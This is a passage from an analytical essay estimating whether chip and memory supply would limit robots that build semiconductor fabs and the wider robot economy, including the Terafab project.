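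Because construction takes so long, robots could also make up for the chips they use by finishing slightly sooner. At the previous section's exchange rate, adjusted for 144 GB of memory, the chips in 10,000 robots could have supplied at most about 900 Rubins. The new fab could make the logic dies for about 320,000 Rubins a month, or over 10,000 a day. If the robots got the fab open just one day earlier, the extra output would far exceed what the data centres gave up, provided that HBM and packaging were also available.

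Saving a day seems easy for robots, since they can work through the night. Exyte says a fab takes 38 months in the United States, from permits and design to the first wafers, compared with about 20 months for a very large one in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes part of Taiwan's speed to round-the-clock construction, which robots could do anywhere. Robots alone couldn't match Taiwan's full speed, because permits also take time and Exyte thinks Taiwan's experienced suppliers are a major reason for its lead.

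### Robots in the rest of the supply chain

The best objection to this calculation is that it counts only the robots on the site, which may be a small part of the total. As the first section noted, a loop without human labour also needs robots to build the lithography machines, purify the chemicals, run the power plants and mine the copper.

There doesn't seem to be a good public count of the people who do these jobs now. The price of a fab gives a rough upper limit, because the people who supply it can't earn more than its buyer pays. Exyte puts the cost of a large fab at over $20 billion, including $4 to 6 billion for the building. If $20 billion all went on wages averaging $50,000 a year, it would pay for 400,000 years of human work. On the assumptions above, a robot does three years of human work in two years, so about 130,000 robots could do the work in two years. At an average wage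 of $10,000, it would take about 670,000 robots.

That limit is too low for a fast expansion. The price of a lithography machine covers normal wear on the factory that made it, but expanding quickly also requires new factories for lithography machines and for the lenses and lasers inside them. The fab also needs chemicals, spare parts and power for as long as it runs. A million robots for one fab is therefore a cautious assumption, and 10 million is a stress test of the argument.

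The table shows the same calculation for these larger fleets, assuming one AI5 and 144 GB of memory per robot. The times are how long one logic fab and one DRAM fab, each making 50,000 wafers a month, would take to make the chips those robots use.

| Robots | Logic wafers | Payback for processors | Payback for memory | Share of a year's leading-edge logic | Share of a year's DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
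| 10,000 | 108 | 1.6 hours | 7 hours | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| 1 million | 10,800 | 6.6 days | 4 weeks | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 108,000 | 2.2 months | 9 months | 2.2% | 2.9% |

A million robots would still make very little difference. A four-week wait for memory is short compared with the years it takes to build a fab, and using 0.3% of the world's DRAM would barely reduce the supply for data centres.

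The tradeoff is closer for ten million robots. They would take nine months of a DRAM fab's output, and at the same exchange rate the chips could have supplied up to 900,000 Rubins. The memory is also larger relative to what AI uses than to the world total. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a projection that cloud companies would use 3 billion GB of high-speed memory in 2026. Ten million robots would need 1.44 billion GB, nearly half as much, though their memory takes fewer wafers per gigabyte.

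A fleet of 10 million robots would support many fabs, because the same mines, power plants and equipment factories would supply them all. The fleet's chips should therefore be compared with the output of all those fabs, rather than one logic fab and one DRAM fab. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry expected to start 18 new fabs in 2025. If the fleet supported 18 large fabs, half making logic and half DRAM, the time needed to make the fleet's chips would fall to about a week for processors and a month for memory.

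TSMC had 83,825 employees and 24 fabs under construction, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide*. If each of those fabs had a crew of 10,000 robots, that would be 240,000 robots. Adding one robot for every employee would bring the total to only about 324,000.

The conclusion changes somewhere between 10 million and 100 million robots. One DRAM fab could supply about 13 million robots a year. Making 35 million in a year would take 10% of the world's DRAM, and making 100 million would take 29%, which would certainly affect data centres. A loop that needed that many robots before it produced any new chips would have to get the robots' chips from existing fabs, which could slow AI development in the meantime.

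Such a fleet couldn't be built in one year. Denain and Rivière consider 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. At that rate, even 10 million would take more than three years and use about 1% of each year's DRAM output. Many of the robots could also be simpler. One that only drives a truck around a mine may not need 144 GB of memory, and 10 million robots with 16 GB each would need 0.3% of a year's DRAM.

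Finished robots are now much scarcer than their chips. A crew of 10,000 would take about a fifth of the humanoids that Counterpoint expects the industry to ship in 2026.

### When one part is missing

Adding up wafers can hide the kind of shortage that stopped the carmakers. The number of robots that a factory can finish depends on the scarcest part:

robots finished = the smallest value of (parts available / parts per robot)

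Ten thousand robots with 50 motors each need 500,000 gate drivers, 500,000 microcontrollers and 3 million power transistors. If the factory has only 400,000 gate drivers, it can finish only 8,000 robots, however many processors it has. A new leading-edge fab wouldn't help, because it makes none of these parts. A loop with no outside suppliers would need logic fabs, memory fabs, several kinds of mature fab, and factories to package and test the chips.

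This could happen in the current shortage. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* lists voltage regulators among the parts in short supply in 2026, along with processors, memory and cabling. Voltage regulators cost little, but a robot's processor can't run without them.

Such a shortage would be a nuisance for a fab's construction crew, but the builder could easily prepare by buying spare chips. At Infineon's estimate of $500 per humanoid, a full spare set of motor, sensor and battery chips for 10,000 robots would cost about $5 million, or 0.025% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Stockpiling spares for 10 million robots would be much harder, because they would cost $5 billion and the order itself might use up the supply.

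### Whether fab builders would get priority

Companies that build fabs could afford to outbid almost anyone for robot chips. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month would bring in $1 billion a month in revenue at $20,000 per wafer, the estimated price for TSMC's 3 nm process. Ten thousand Jetson Thor modules at the large-order price of $4,999 cost about $50 million, or a day and a half of that revenue. If a chip shortage threatened to delay the fab by a month, its owner could pay ten times the normal price and still come out ahead, as long as customers were waiting for the wafers.

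On these numbers, buyers of household robots seem unlikely to outbid fab builders for memory, a possibility raised in the first section. To do so, a household would have to value a robot that does the laundry more than a chipmaker values one whose absence is delaying a $20 billion factory.

Chipmakers also have unusual influence over supply. Samsung makes both DRAM and leading-edge processors, so it could set aside wafers for robots on its own building sites. TSMC would need permission to make extra copies of a customer's design, but the customer would probably agree if the new fab was going to make its chips.

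Small contractors, rather than the builder, may be the ones buying the robots. Yue describes fab projects that divide work such as the electrical installation into smaller packages so that several small firms can take part. A small electrical contractor has no long-term contract with Micron and would have to buy finished robots at the market price. The chipmaker could solve this by buying the robots and lending them to the contractors.

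The rest of the supply chain would be harder to prioritize. A copper mine sells to thousands of customers, and its owner may not know that some of the metal will end up in a fab. If the mine can't get robots, the effect on chip production is indirect, and no chipmaker has an obvious reason to pay for them. The mine would have to bid against everyone else who wants robots. This difficulty matters most for fleets of several million robots, which are also the ones large enough to affect chip supply.

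Human crews, who build fabs now, could also fill some of the gaps if robots were scarce, though they would take longer. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* estimates that $400 billion of American projects in advanced industries would need 200,000 to 300,000 more skilled workers, or 10,000 to 15,000 for each $20 billion. Human crews are therefore scarce too, but not so scarce that construction has stopped.

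### Chips inside chip-making machines

A fab's machines contain chips as well. A lithography machine needs processors to position the wafer, motor controllers to move it and sensors to check the result. Inspection machines process large numbers of images, so they probably need the most computing power.

Manufacturers don't seem to publish how many chips each machine contains, but even a very high guess gives a modest total. If each of Exyte's 2,000 machines had as much computing power as an Nvidia NVL72 rack, which has 72 Rubins, the fab would need 144,000 Rubins. Their logic would take about 22,500 wafers, or two weeks of the fab's output. Hardly any machine has nearly that much computing power. If each machine contained 1,000 GB of DRAM, which is still generous, the total would be 2 million GB, slightly more than the memory in 10,000 robots.

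Missing a single part is a more serious risk for these machines than the total number of chips they need. During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, equipment makers struggled to get chips, which delayed some of the machines that chipmakers needed to end the shortage. Equipment makers can reduce the risk by keeping spares, and chipmakers have a strong reason to supply them first.

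## Whether chip supply limits the growth of robot fleets

The robots that build fabs need so few chips that a shortage wouldn't delay them for long. But if robots take over physical work across the economy, their makers' demand for chips could double every year while chip output grows by perhaps a fifth. On those assumptions, robots would use about 30% of the world's DRAM some time in the second half of the 2030s. Chip supply would soon limit the growth of the robot fleet, slowing it a lot, but it would probably slow the robot-fab loop much less.

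### The industrial explosion

In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast a robot economy might grow. They call it a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

"The Industrial Explosion" divides rapid industrial growth driven by AI into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising them. The paper's guess is that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would be about three times better organised, and the number of manual workers would double as people left desk jobs. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. The supply of chips for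 robots matters mostly in the second stage.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double at the start of that stage. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so if all of it went into new factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

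Their other estimate starts from wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as the average worker, might earn six times as much, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Then they shorten it to about a year because AI would do the work of engineers and managers. They give this method less weight. An appendix gives a more cautious estimate of a few years, rather than months or decades.

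Growth could then speed up. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same workforce makes twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and so on:

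3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

If the acceleration continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something has to stop it. Based on a comparison with fruit flies and rats, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the time robots take to double in number might stop falling once it reaches days or weeks.

They don't consider the supply of chips for robots in their growth estimates. They set resource limits aside, arguing that economies have always got round shortages through substitution and greater efficiency. But they add that one kind of equipment could hold back everything else if its cost fell more slowly.

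Chip supply can limit the growth of robot fleets while fabs are full, because robot makers need physical wafers and memory, and new fabs are slow to build. In the figures Davidson and Hadshar collect, computing has improved far faster than any other technology, but cheaper computing in the long run doesn't help much during a shortage.

### Would robots speed up chipmaking?

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States doubts that robots would increase chip output much. The engineer considers a scenario in which AI can suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids arrive at the same moment. Even then, the engineer estimates, world chip output would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%. Growth in advanced chips (7 nm and below) would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

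All these figures come from multiplying the old growth rate by 1.2 or 1.3. The engineer is 70% to 80% confident about what holds chipmakers back, but calls the size of the increase a guess.

Lithography machines are the tightest constraint on the engineer's list. Only ASML makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips. It can produce about 65 a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly alone takes four to five months.

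A fab also needs time to make a new process work. The process has thousands of steps that affect each other in ways nobody can fully simulate, so engineers run real wafers, look for defects, change the settings and try again. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but a wafer still takes months to go through the fab. Concrete also needs about a month to reach full strength, and new machines need weeks or months of test runs.

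The engineer thinks humanoids would add little inside the fab, because simpler machines already move the wafers and people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test the robots for months before using them. New technicians can learn entry-level work in 8 to 10 weeks, less time than it would take to build millions of robots.

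If the engineer is right, the world would have only 4% to 6% more chips after three years than it would have had anyway. That is believable, because a new fab takes about three years to build.

The estimate is much less convincing for the following decade. It covers robots that work in or build fabs, but barely covers robots that could build factories for lithography machines and their parts. ASML's output depends on its suppliers' factories and on people with rare skills. A large enough robot workforce could expand the factories, though this would take time. The engineer partly accepts this, and would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to over 200 within two years.

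The starting figures of 7% and 14% may also be too low, because chipmakers have begun to expand much faster without help from robots.

### How fast chipmakers are expanding

박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* that TSMC's forecast of its quarterly equipment needs was 25% above its end-of-2025 plan in the first quarter of 2026 and 90% above it in July. The company is building or expanding 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, whereas in the past it worked on four or five at a time.

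TSMC still doesn't think this will be enough, and it has trouble finding skilled construction workers. So robots that could build fabs might help more than the Samsung engineer expects, even if robots working inside them wouldn't.

American chipmaking is growing quickly too. The industry association SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs in the United States to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, or about 31% a year, according to 이 (2026), in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*. World output won't necessarily grow as fast, because the United States has a fairly small share of production and some of the money pays for more expensive machines rather than more of them.

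The forecast mentioned earlier is for memory output to grow by 26% in 2026, although new DRAM fabs won't add substantial output until 2028. Growth of 20% a year is therefore a reasonable central assumption for DRAM, measured in gigabytes. The calculations below also use 7%, which is probably too low for memory because manufacturers keep fitting more gigabytes on each wafer, and 40%, which would require a construction boom lasting years.

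### When robots would take a large share

If robot production grows faster than chip output, the robots' share of the chips rises. With r as the yearly growth of robot production, c as the yearly growth of chip output and a constant amount of memory per robot:

share after t years = starting share × ((1 + r) / (1 + c))^t

For small growth rates, the share grows at roughly r minus c. If robot production grows by 10% a year and chip output by 7%, the share grows by about 3% a year.

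Suppose robots start with 3% of the world's DRAM, which is what 10 million humanoids with 144 GB each would take of 2026 output. If robot production doubles every year and DRAM output grows by 20%, the share is multiplied by 2 / 1.2, or 1.67, each year. It reaches 30% after:

ln(10) / ln(1.67) ≈ 4.5 years

The table shows how many years it takes to go from 3% to 30% at other rates.

| Robot production | Chip output grows 7% a year | 20% a year | 40% a year |
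|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 50% a year | 6.8 | 10.3 | 33 |
| Doubles every year | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Doubles every six months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The growth rate of robot production matters more than the speed of fab building, at least within these ranges. If the number of robots doubles every six months, even 40% annual growth in chip supply delays a shortage by only a few months. If robot production grows by 50% a year, the same growth in chip supply delays it by decades.

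The date depends on when the 4.5 years begin. Denain and Rivière think 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 only if parts makers expand aggressively. By then, DRAM output, growing 20% a year, would have doubled, so those robots would take 1.4% of it instead of 3%. Their share would reach 30% in late 2036. If factories make 3 million a year at the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, the share would not reach 30% until 2039.

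Robot makers would also need enough gears, which are scarcer than chips today, and customers for hundreds of millions of robots a year. If either proved hard to find, production would stop doubling before chips ran short.

The 30% ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. Phones, laptops and other consumer devices use roughly that share of chips today, so a robot industry that large could hardly grow without taking chips from other buyers. The true ceiling depends on what those buyers would pay, but the exact figure doesn't matter much at these growth rates, because the robots' share would rise from 30% to 60% in another 16 months.

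### Ways to put off the limit

Halving the memory in each robot halves the share, which delays the 30% mark by:

ln(2) / ln(1.67) ≈ 1.4 years, or 16 months

By the same formula, Tesla's decision to give AI6 144 GB of memory instead of 216 GB lets the fleet grow for about nine and a half months longer before DRAM supply limits it. Going from 144 GB to 16 GB would add over four years, but robots with so little memory would probably need more help from data centres, whose accelerators also need DRAM.

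Reducing the memory per robot every year would delay the limit more than a single cut. If designers reduced it by 20% a year, the share would take 8 years to reach 30%, instead of 4.5. But forecasters expect memory per robot to grow. Counterpoint's averages of 19 GB per humanoid in 2026 and 39 GB in 2030 imply an increase of about 20% a year. If that continued, the share would reach 30% about 14 months sooner than in the 4.5-year case.

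Making some robot processors on older production lines could delay a shortage of leading-edge wafers. If half the robots used these chips, robots would need half as many leading-edge wafers, and the shortage would come about 15 months later, assuming leading-edge output grows by 14% a year. These chips would be slower or use more power. Using older processes for memory would make a memory shortage worse, because each wafer would hold fewer gigabytes.

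Building fabs faster helps less than the table suggests, since the extra output comes late. Suppose chipmakers decide today to raise output growth from 20% to 40% a year, but the first new fabs take three years to open. By then the robots' share is already 14%, and it reaches 30% about two years later. The faster growth delays the limit by only eight months. Chipmakers would have to start building years before they could see the robot orders, a risk that memory company executives will know from earlier booms that ended in a glut.

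### Growth after the limit

The number of robots that factories can make each year is:

robots per year = (robots' share × chip output) / chips per robot

Once robots' share of chip output stops rising, robot production can grow only if chip output grows or each robot uses fewer chips. If chip output grows by 20% a year and chip use per robot stays the same, robot production also grows by 20%. If designers also cut the memory in each robot by 10% a year, production grows by about 33% (1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33). Either rate would be a sharp slowdown for an industry that had been doubling.

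The fleet's growth would slow more gradually. In the example that starts with 10 million robots a year, factories make about 225 million a year when the share reaches 30%, and about 450 million are in use, assuming none have worn out. If the share then stays at 30%, factories make 270 million the next year, so the fleet still grows by 60%. It grows by 45% the year after, and the rate slowly falls towards 20%.

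After five years there would be about 2.5 billion robots, compared with over 14 billion if production had continued to double. Limited chip supply would therefore have prevented more than four fifths of the growth. Even so, working at human speed for 6,000 hours a year each, the 2.5 billion robots could do as much physical work as 7.5 billion people working full time.

The slow growth of chip supply is hard to reconcile with the fastest version of the industrial explosion, in which doubling times shrink to months and then weeks. A robot fleet that doubled every six months would go from using 3% of the world's DRAM to 30% in less time than it takes to build a fab. Growth could keep accelerating only if robots learned to build fabs far more quickly, if their computers needed much less memory, or if someone invented a different way to make chips.

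### The effect on fab builders

The robot-fab loop could suffer in two ways. There might be too few robots to build fabs, or too few accelerators for AI research.

A limit of 225 million robots a year seems unlikely to slow fab construction much. Even the stress test, which assumes that a fab and its supply chain need 10 million robots, requires less than a twentieth of that number. Chipmakers could also outbid nearly everyone else for robots.

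High robot prices could do some harm indirectly, by slowing the expansion of mines, power companies and machine makers. But the chip shortage would itself make expansion worthwhile for those companies, and many could afford the robots.

### The effect on AI research

The second effect could be larger. If 225 million robots each need 144 GB of memory, together they need about 32 billion GB. At the conversion rate used earlier, that much memory would supply 17 to 20 million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, including their server memory.

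For comparison, HBM production in 2026 is about 4.5 billion GB, enough for roughly 16 million Rubins. If production grows by 20% a year, there would be enough for about 35 million a year by the time robots reach a 30% share. If all the robots' memory came at the expense of AI, there would be about half as many new accelerators as otherwise. If data centres gave up 30% of the memory robots need and other buyers gave up the rest, as in the example in the section on who gets the chips, there would be about 15% fewer.

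These losses can be expressed as delays. Forethought states that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 41% a year. If each accelerator improves at that rate and the number of new accelerators grows by 20% a year, their total computing power grows each year by a factor of 1.2 × 1.41, or about 1.7. At that pace, losing half of the new accelerators sets AI back by about 16 months, and losing 15% sets it back by just under four months.

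These are delays rather than a permanent slowdown. Once the robots' share levels off, the supply of accelerators grows as fast as before, but from a lower starting point. While the share is rising, the supply grows more slowly each year, and AI research might produce fewer improvements in chips and algorithms, which would make the delay somewhat longer.

The delay is less worrying for AI progress if, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, AI automates office work and research before physical work. By the time robots needed a third of the world's memory, AI might already be very capable. Robots could also help data centres by building power stations, which would be especially useful if electricity were scarcer than chips.

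A country or company choosing between robots and accelerators would probably want some of each. The first million robots that can build fabs and power stations are worth far more to the loop than the memory they use. But the two-hundred-millionth robot, which may do chores such as folding towels, contributes almost nothing to the loop, and its memory might contribute more in an accelerator.

### Musk's attempt to escape the limit

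Tesla and SpaceX are trying to get round the limit by building new chip capacity through their Terafab project. In November 2025, Musk told Tesla's shareholders that even the best case for its suppliers' chip production was "still not enough", according to I-Connect007's *Tesla Weighs Building ‘Gigantic’ Chip Fab to Meet AI Demand* (2025). When he launched the project in March 2026, he said that demand from Tesla and SpaceX would exceed the output of every chip factory in the world, S&P Global reports. In April, TSMC's C.C. Wei warned that there are no shortcuts to building fabs. Musk replied that Terafab wouldn't exist if TSMC could keep up with his demand, according to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist*.

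Musk's Terafab plan starts at 100,000 wafers a month and rises to a million. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab has informally given equipment makers the million-wafer figure, with about 700,000 wafers for memory and over 300,000 for logic. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, can process 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to InternetUA's *Terafab Маска планує вийти на масштаби Samsung із виробництва чипів* (2026). Musk therefore wants to match in a few years the memory capacity that Samsung built over decades, and to make advanced processors on the same site.

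The newsletter TechSoda reports that Musk thinks memory could limit AI more than processors do. His view makes sense given Tesla's trouble getting enough memory.

### How many robots Terafab could supply

If the first 100,000 wafers a month are split like the final million, with 70% for memory and 30% for logic, a year's output would be 840,000 memory wafers and 360,000 logic wafers. At 93 good AI5 chips per wafer, the logic wafers would supply processors for 33 million robots. Memory would run out first. At 3,100 GB per wafer, before losses, the memory wafers would supply 2.6 billion GB of DRAM, enough for 27 million robots with 96 GB each or 18 million with 144 GB.

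Robots won't get all of the output. Musk expects xAI to take the vast majority, and Tesla's cars need chips as well. The last row of the table assumes that robots get a fifth, which is only a guess.

| Robots supplied per year | 100,000 wafers a month | 1 million wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| All output, 144 GB per robot | 18 million | 180 million |
| All output, 96 GB per robot | 27 million | 270 million |
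| A fifth of output, 96 GB per robot | 5.4 million | 54 million |

Even a fifth of the first target would be far more than Tesla needs for Optimus in the near future. Tesla's eventual goal is 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. At 96 GB each, those robots would take about 3,600 wafers a month, less than 4% of the first target.

SpaceX's planned data centres in space explain Terafab's size much better. Musk wants it to produce enough chips each year for a terawatt (a trillion watts) of computing. Assuming an accelerator and its share of the server use 2 kilowatts, Terafab would have to make 500 million accelerators a year. At 14 Rubins per wafer, the more generous of the two earlier estimates, they would need about 36 million logic wafers, over seven times the world's leading-edge output in 2026. Their HBM alone would total 144 billion GB, nearly three times the world's DRAM output.

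Musk's claim that his companies need more chips than the whole world produces is therefore correct if he really wants a terawatt a year, but robots account for little of that demand. By the same calculation, Terafab's 300,000 logic wafers a month could make about 50 million accelerators a year, or only a tenth of that terawatt.

The plan includes making chips for Optimus robots. Ten thousand of them, with 96 GB each, would need about 420 wafers for their processors and memory, or three hours of output at the first target. If the robots could do useful construction work, Tesla would have good reason to use them on its own building site. They can't do that yet, so human crews will have to build at least the first phase.

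### What has happened so far

Terafab has gone from a presentation to a construction site within a few months. In April 2026, Tesla was contacting major equipment makers, including Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research (TrendForce, *TSMC on Terafab*, 2026). By August, the first phase had a budget of $16.8 billion (Yu, *Inside Terafab*, 2026). The complex in Grimes County, Texas, could cover up to 100 million square feet, and Musk said it would be the largest building in the world (ABC News, *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory*, 2026).

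In September, the South Korean company Hanmi reportedly won an order for advanced packaging equipment for the Terafab chip plant (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). Late that month, workers at the plant's site had poured concrete foundations and were still clearing land (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*).

The order to Hanmi fits advice Musk received at the start. People in the industry thought that starting with 2 nm chips would be extremely hard and that packaging would be an easier way in, according to TrendForce's *Musk’s Terafab Vision Raises Questions Over TSMC Impact* (2026). But a packaging plant alone wouldn't add any processors or memory.

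In early November, Terafab's buyers visited Japan to discuss delivery dates and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026) reports that suppliers have grown more interested as the chip shortage continues. The chief executive of Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing machines, said in October that a project he didn't name was becoming real and might become a meaningful long-term market. But in November InternetUA described Terafab as still at an early stage, and the million wafers a month are a long-term goal, with no firm orders behind most of them.

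### Who would run the factory

Intel is a partner in Terafab, and InternetUA reports that Terafab would use Intel's 14A process for logic. That process is a generation beyond 2 nm. Musk confirmed in early October that he had also been talking to TSMC. The plan then was for Terafab to supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026).

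TSMC confirmed the talks on 15 October but made control of the fab a condition (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). Both sides' positions are understandable. TSMC's main advantage is its knowledge of how to get good chips from a new process, and it would be reluctant to teach that to a customer who is also working with Intel. Musk started Terafab to depend less on TSMC.

In early November, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report that Musk might let TSMC build and run the factory after all. That would make the project far more likely to produce good chips. But the factory would then be more like an ordinary TSMC fab with a very large customer, and would do less to reduce Musk's dependence on existing suppliers.

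### Doubts about time, money and experience

In October Musk said that Terafab would start mass production in the second half of 2028, about two years after work began on the foundations. By Wei's estimate of how long a fab takes, the first wafers could just about be ready by then, but full output would come between 2029 and 2031. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

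The first phase's budget of $16.8 billion also looks small, since TechSoda puts the cost of one ordinary advanced fab at about $25 billion. If such a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, making a million a month would take 20 fabs and cost $500 billion. The investor Ron Baron has suggested a total of $1 trillion, which is over 20 times Tesla's cash and short-term investments. 金融界 reports that Musk didn't dispute the scale but said the money would come in stages.

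Inexperience may be a bigger problem than money. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run a large fab. According to *Musk’s terafab*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the plan "virtually impossible" because TSMC has spent decades refining its skills. 金融界 points out that TSMC itself needed almost two years to get good yields from its 3 nm process, and that Samsung took 20 years to bring its DRAM costs to their present level. Logic and DRAM also need different processes and experts. Intel or TSMC could supply the knowledge for logic, but neither makes DRAM. In May, TechInsights (2026) considered it an open question whether Terafab would work with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron on memory, or develop the technology in-house.

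Musk has built large factories quickly before, and sceptics were wrong about some of them, but a fab has less room for error than a car factory. A small fault in one of a fab's thousands of steps may leave it with no working chips, whereas a car with a slightly crooked panel can still be sold.

Even a successful Terafab might not add its full output to the world's supply. TSMC, Samsung and Micron are all trying to expand at the same time, and Terafab needs machines from the same toolmakers. If the toolmakers build more factories in response, Terafab will make world chip output grow faster, and robot makers everywhere will benefit. If they don't, many of the machines that arrive in Texas would otherwise have gone to other chipmakers, and the extra memory for Musk's robots will come mainly at the expense of other companies' robots.
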